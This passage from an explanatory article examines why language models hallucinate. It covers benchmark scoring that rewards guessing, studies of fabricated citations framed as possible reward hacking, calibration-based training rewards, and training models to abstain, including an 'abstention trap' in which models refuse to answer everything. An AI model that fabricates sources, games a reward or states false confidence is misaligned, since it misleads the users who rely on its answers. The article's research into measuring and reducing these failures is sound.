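The first row is ordinary accuracy. With no penalty, the expected score is *p*, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. The second row is the net score that AA-Omniscience uses.

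A test can create the same incentives without penalizing wrong answers by giving *t* points for an abstention. If the threshold *t* is 0.75, the model would choose between a guaranteed 0.75 points for abstaining and a 60% chance of 1 point for answering.

School examiners have long known this, and older versions of the American SAT deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state how errors are scored, and that established benchmarks should adopt such rules. They argue that separate tests of hallucination won't change much if the most prominent leaderboards still reward guessing.

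### Is the scoring really to blame?

Leaderboards can't fully explain why models guess. The leading companies compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience ranged from 4% to 59% or more in autumn 2026. Accuracy scores may push every company towards building models that guess, but companies can evidently resist that pressure.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations. One is later training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. The other is a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, though the proof doesn't rule out a model that abstains when it lacks the answer.

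Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether incentives explain why models invent references. The experiments put 900 questions about American court cases, scientific papers and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. The questions asked for well-known works, obscure works or works that didn't exist. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% for models with later training. Explicitly asking for citations raised the rate sharply in models with later training but not in base models.

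These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. A simple scoring program, given only surface features of the citations and not whether the works existed, scored the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. But Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it didn't. The trained models may just have been better at following an instruction to supply references. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive explanation is "possibly, but not proven". Proving it would require changing the reward during training.

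In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different rewards. Rewarding only right answers increased the model's calibration error on new subjects from 40 to 46 points, while a reward that also scored its confidence reduced the error to 21. This is good evidence that right-or-wrong scoring causes overconfidence when developers use it directly as a training reward. It is harder to establish how much public leaderboards contribute.

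Another objection concerns the bound itself. An earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had no prompts and counted a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text contained it. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version adds prompts and abstentions and separates valid statements from errors, but it still deals with idealised facts, so it can't predict the error rate of a particular chatbot.

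A truthful model can still be well calibrated under the theorem, even though fewer errors require a larger δ, because δ concerns the probabilities with which a model writes text, not the confidence it states. A model could depart from the training text by abstaining more often and still state its confidence accurately when it answers.

### Does the argument apply to models that search?

The argument about scoring applies to models with or without web search. If the search finds nothing useful and the test gives no credit for abstaining, guessing is still the best choice. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes this problem in AI search agents, which never learn when to abstain if they are rewarded only for right answers.

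The singleton bound is less of a constraint when a model can search the web. It limits what a model can learn from a fixed set of training examples, and the right web page can supply information that wasn't in them. A model can correctly give a birthday that appeared only once, in an old obituary, if the search engine finds the obituary. But search doesn't stop a model from misreading the page or help it count letters.

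Search therefore leaves fewer questions on which a model has to guess, but it doesn't make the model less likely to guess on the rest. Search also adds a step before each answer and depends on what the search engine finds.

### Checking for consistency

A model can also check its own answers. Kalai and colleagues had each of four leading models from 2025 answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave its first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The idea is that a model that has learned a date will usually repeat it, while one that is guessing will often give a different date the second time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday.

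The shares of wrong answers in this table are calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Right answers, without → with check | Wrong answers, without → with check | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | About 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | About 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | About 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | About 0.3 |

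With the check, three of the models gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers, and every model avoided about two or more wrong answers for each right one it lost. That is a good trade for most purposes, but it lowers accuracy, so a company that advertised its accuracy on SimpleQA would have a reason not to use the check.

The check also requires running the model three times instead of once. With the check, Grok 4 left about half of the questions unanswered, up from about 4%, and chatbot users dislike getting no answer. The check also doesn't catch a false answer that the model gives every time.

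### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the training reward instead. Their model had to output a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward was 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty based on the Brier score, which was (1 − *q*)² if the answer was right and *q*² if it was wrong.

To see why this rewards honesty, suppose that the model's real chance of being right is *p*. Its expected reward is

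*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only if *q* equals *p*, so the model scores best on average by stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, its expected score is 0.36 points if it states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90% and 0.20 if it claims to be certain. When the model states its real chance, its expected score is *p*², which increases with *p*, so it also scores better by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

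Right answers must earn a point because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With some other penalties, a deliberately wrong answer can still score higher than an honest one even when right answers earn a point. Under the logarithmic penalty, which is common in forecasting, an honest answer with 60% confidence has an expected reward of about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0.

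Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 questions that came with several paragraphs of text. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including mathematics, science and trivia. As before, guessing would give a ranking score of 50%:

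| Test | Reward in training | Right answers | Calibration error (ECE) in points | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions | None (base model) | 40% | 53 | 54% |
| | Right answers only | 63% | 37 | 50% |
| | Right answers and honest confidence | 62% | 3 | 69% |
| New subjects | None (base model) | 53% | 40 | 54% |
| | Right answers only | 54% | 46 | 50% |
| | Right answers and honest confidence | 56% | 21 | 68% |

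On similar questions, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On new subjects, it roughly halved the error compared with the base model, to a still large 21 points. The improvement in the ranking score carried over better, so the model's confidence was still useful for deciding which answers to check.

Producing accurate confidence scores also took more computing. The model wrote 249 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer instead of 92, because it analysed its uncertainty before giving a score. Without the analysis, it needed only 113 tokens, and its calibration error on similar questions was 9 points. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its error from 37 points to 34.

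In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained models on mathematics, after first training one of them on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis. On other subjects, that model had the lowest calibration error, 18 points, but answered only 44% of questions correctly, compared with 51% for the model without this extra training. The researchers suspect that the examples made it lose some of its earlier knowledge.

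All of these results come from a small model, and a much larger one might not respond the same way. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as the confidence it gives with its answer.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can also train a model with the penalties from the threshold rule, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a negative score for a wrong answer. The size of the reward or penalty determines how cautious the model becomes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for abstaining directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and fewer hallucinations.

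However, fixed rewards can make a model abstain too much. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question and learns from the differences between their rewards. Early in training most of its answers are wrong, so abstaining usually gets a higher reward than answering. Once the model abstains every time, all the rewards for a question are equal and it can't learn from them. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and finds that it can keep accuracy from improving or even lower it.

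Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by adjusting the reward for abstaining to each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* first estimates how often a search agent would get the question right. If the estimate is 30%, abstaining earns a basic reward of 0.7, while answering earns 0.3 on average. If it is 80%, abstaining earns only 0.2. The method also penalizes the agent for abstaining too often. *TIAR* bases the adjustment on the model's several attempts at the same question. It kept the model's original accuracy and did better than a fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, only slightly more than half.

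### One model for every threshold?

Ideally, a single model would guess freely when the user wants ideas and abstain readily when a mistake would be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues tested this by telling the four leading models how they would score each answer. When they said that abstaining would earn half a point, which is equivalent to a threshold of 50%, the models' net scores improved:

| Model | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
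|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 |

The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better never answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) calls leading models "penalty-blind" because penalties stated in a prompt had so little effect on them.

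Training can make models more sensitive to penalties for wrong answers, but it is easier to train several models than one adjustable model. Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained models with different penalties on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions. Each penalty produced a model with its own level of caution, and these models did better than a single model meant to adapt to different penalties. A system can also pass a question to another model when the first one abstains, though this takes extra queries.

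In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the instruction Kalai and colleagues had proposed, using a random threshold for each question. The model gave fewer wrong answers overall as training progressed, but the threshold in the prompt barely affected how often it abstained. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a new training method for the same purpose. Models whose caution can be controlled are therefore a realistic goal, but stating the threshold during training has not been enough to produce them.

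### How sure is sure enough?

Even a perfectly calibrated model needs a confidence threshold for answering. The penalty in the scoring rule can be read as the number of right answers someone would give up to avoid one wrong one. Someone who would give up three should want a threshold of 75%, and someone who would give up nine should want 90%, while even 10% might be enough for a pub quiz.

A threshold of 75% is the lowest confidence at which the model may answer. Many answers will be more certain than that, so fewer than a quarter should be wrong, but only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If it is 90% confident in answers that are right only 70% of the time, it will give them all, and each will have an expected score of −0.2.

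Medical questions usually need a higher threshold than trivia, but the scoring rule treats an abstention as harmless, and sometimes not answering also does harm. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and no answer loses 1, perhaps because the user can't reach a doctor. Answering is then better if *p* − 3(1 − *p*) > −1, so the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. The threshold therefore depends on whether the user can check the answer or get help elsewhere, as well as on the subject.

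The public exercises give developers little guidance on how confident a model should be before it answers. Rule 68 of the public constitution requires "high confidence" without defining it. The rules from the collective dialogues treat medical advice, vaccines and wars separately, but they set no confidence thresholds. They only restrict what the AI may discuss and which sources it may use. A chatbot could follow all the rules about sources and still answer when it is only 55% confident.

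Companies' published rules also leave the choice open. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero for a wrong answer fits this ranking, so the threshold could be 1% or 99%. The net score Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6 is more specific because it implies a threshold of 50%. But reporting that score doesn't commit the company to using the threshold in training.

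Users could set the threshold themselves, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, they rarely do. A chatbot would usually have to infer the stakes from the question, which means estimating the harm of a mistake as well as its likelihood. It could instead state its confidence as a percentage and let the user decide whether that is enough, but this works only if the percentage is reliable. The model that Damani and colleagues trained had a calibration error of 21 points on new subjects. With an error that large, a stated 75% might mean little more than an even chance.

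Organisers of public exercises could ask about confidence thresholds without asking anyone to think in probabilities. They could show people two chatbots, one that gives more right answers and one that gives fewer wrong ones, and ask which they would choose for a quiz, a legal deadline or a child's medicine. Developers would learn from these choices how many right answers people would give up to avoid a wrong one in each case, which they can't learn from a vote for "high confidence".
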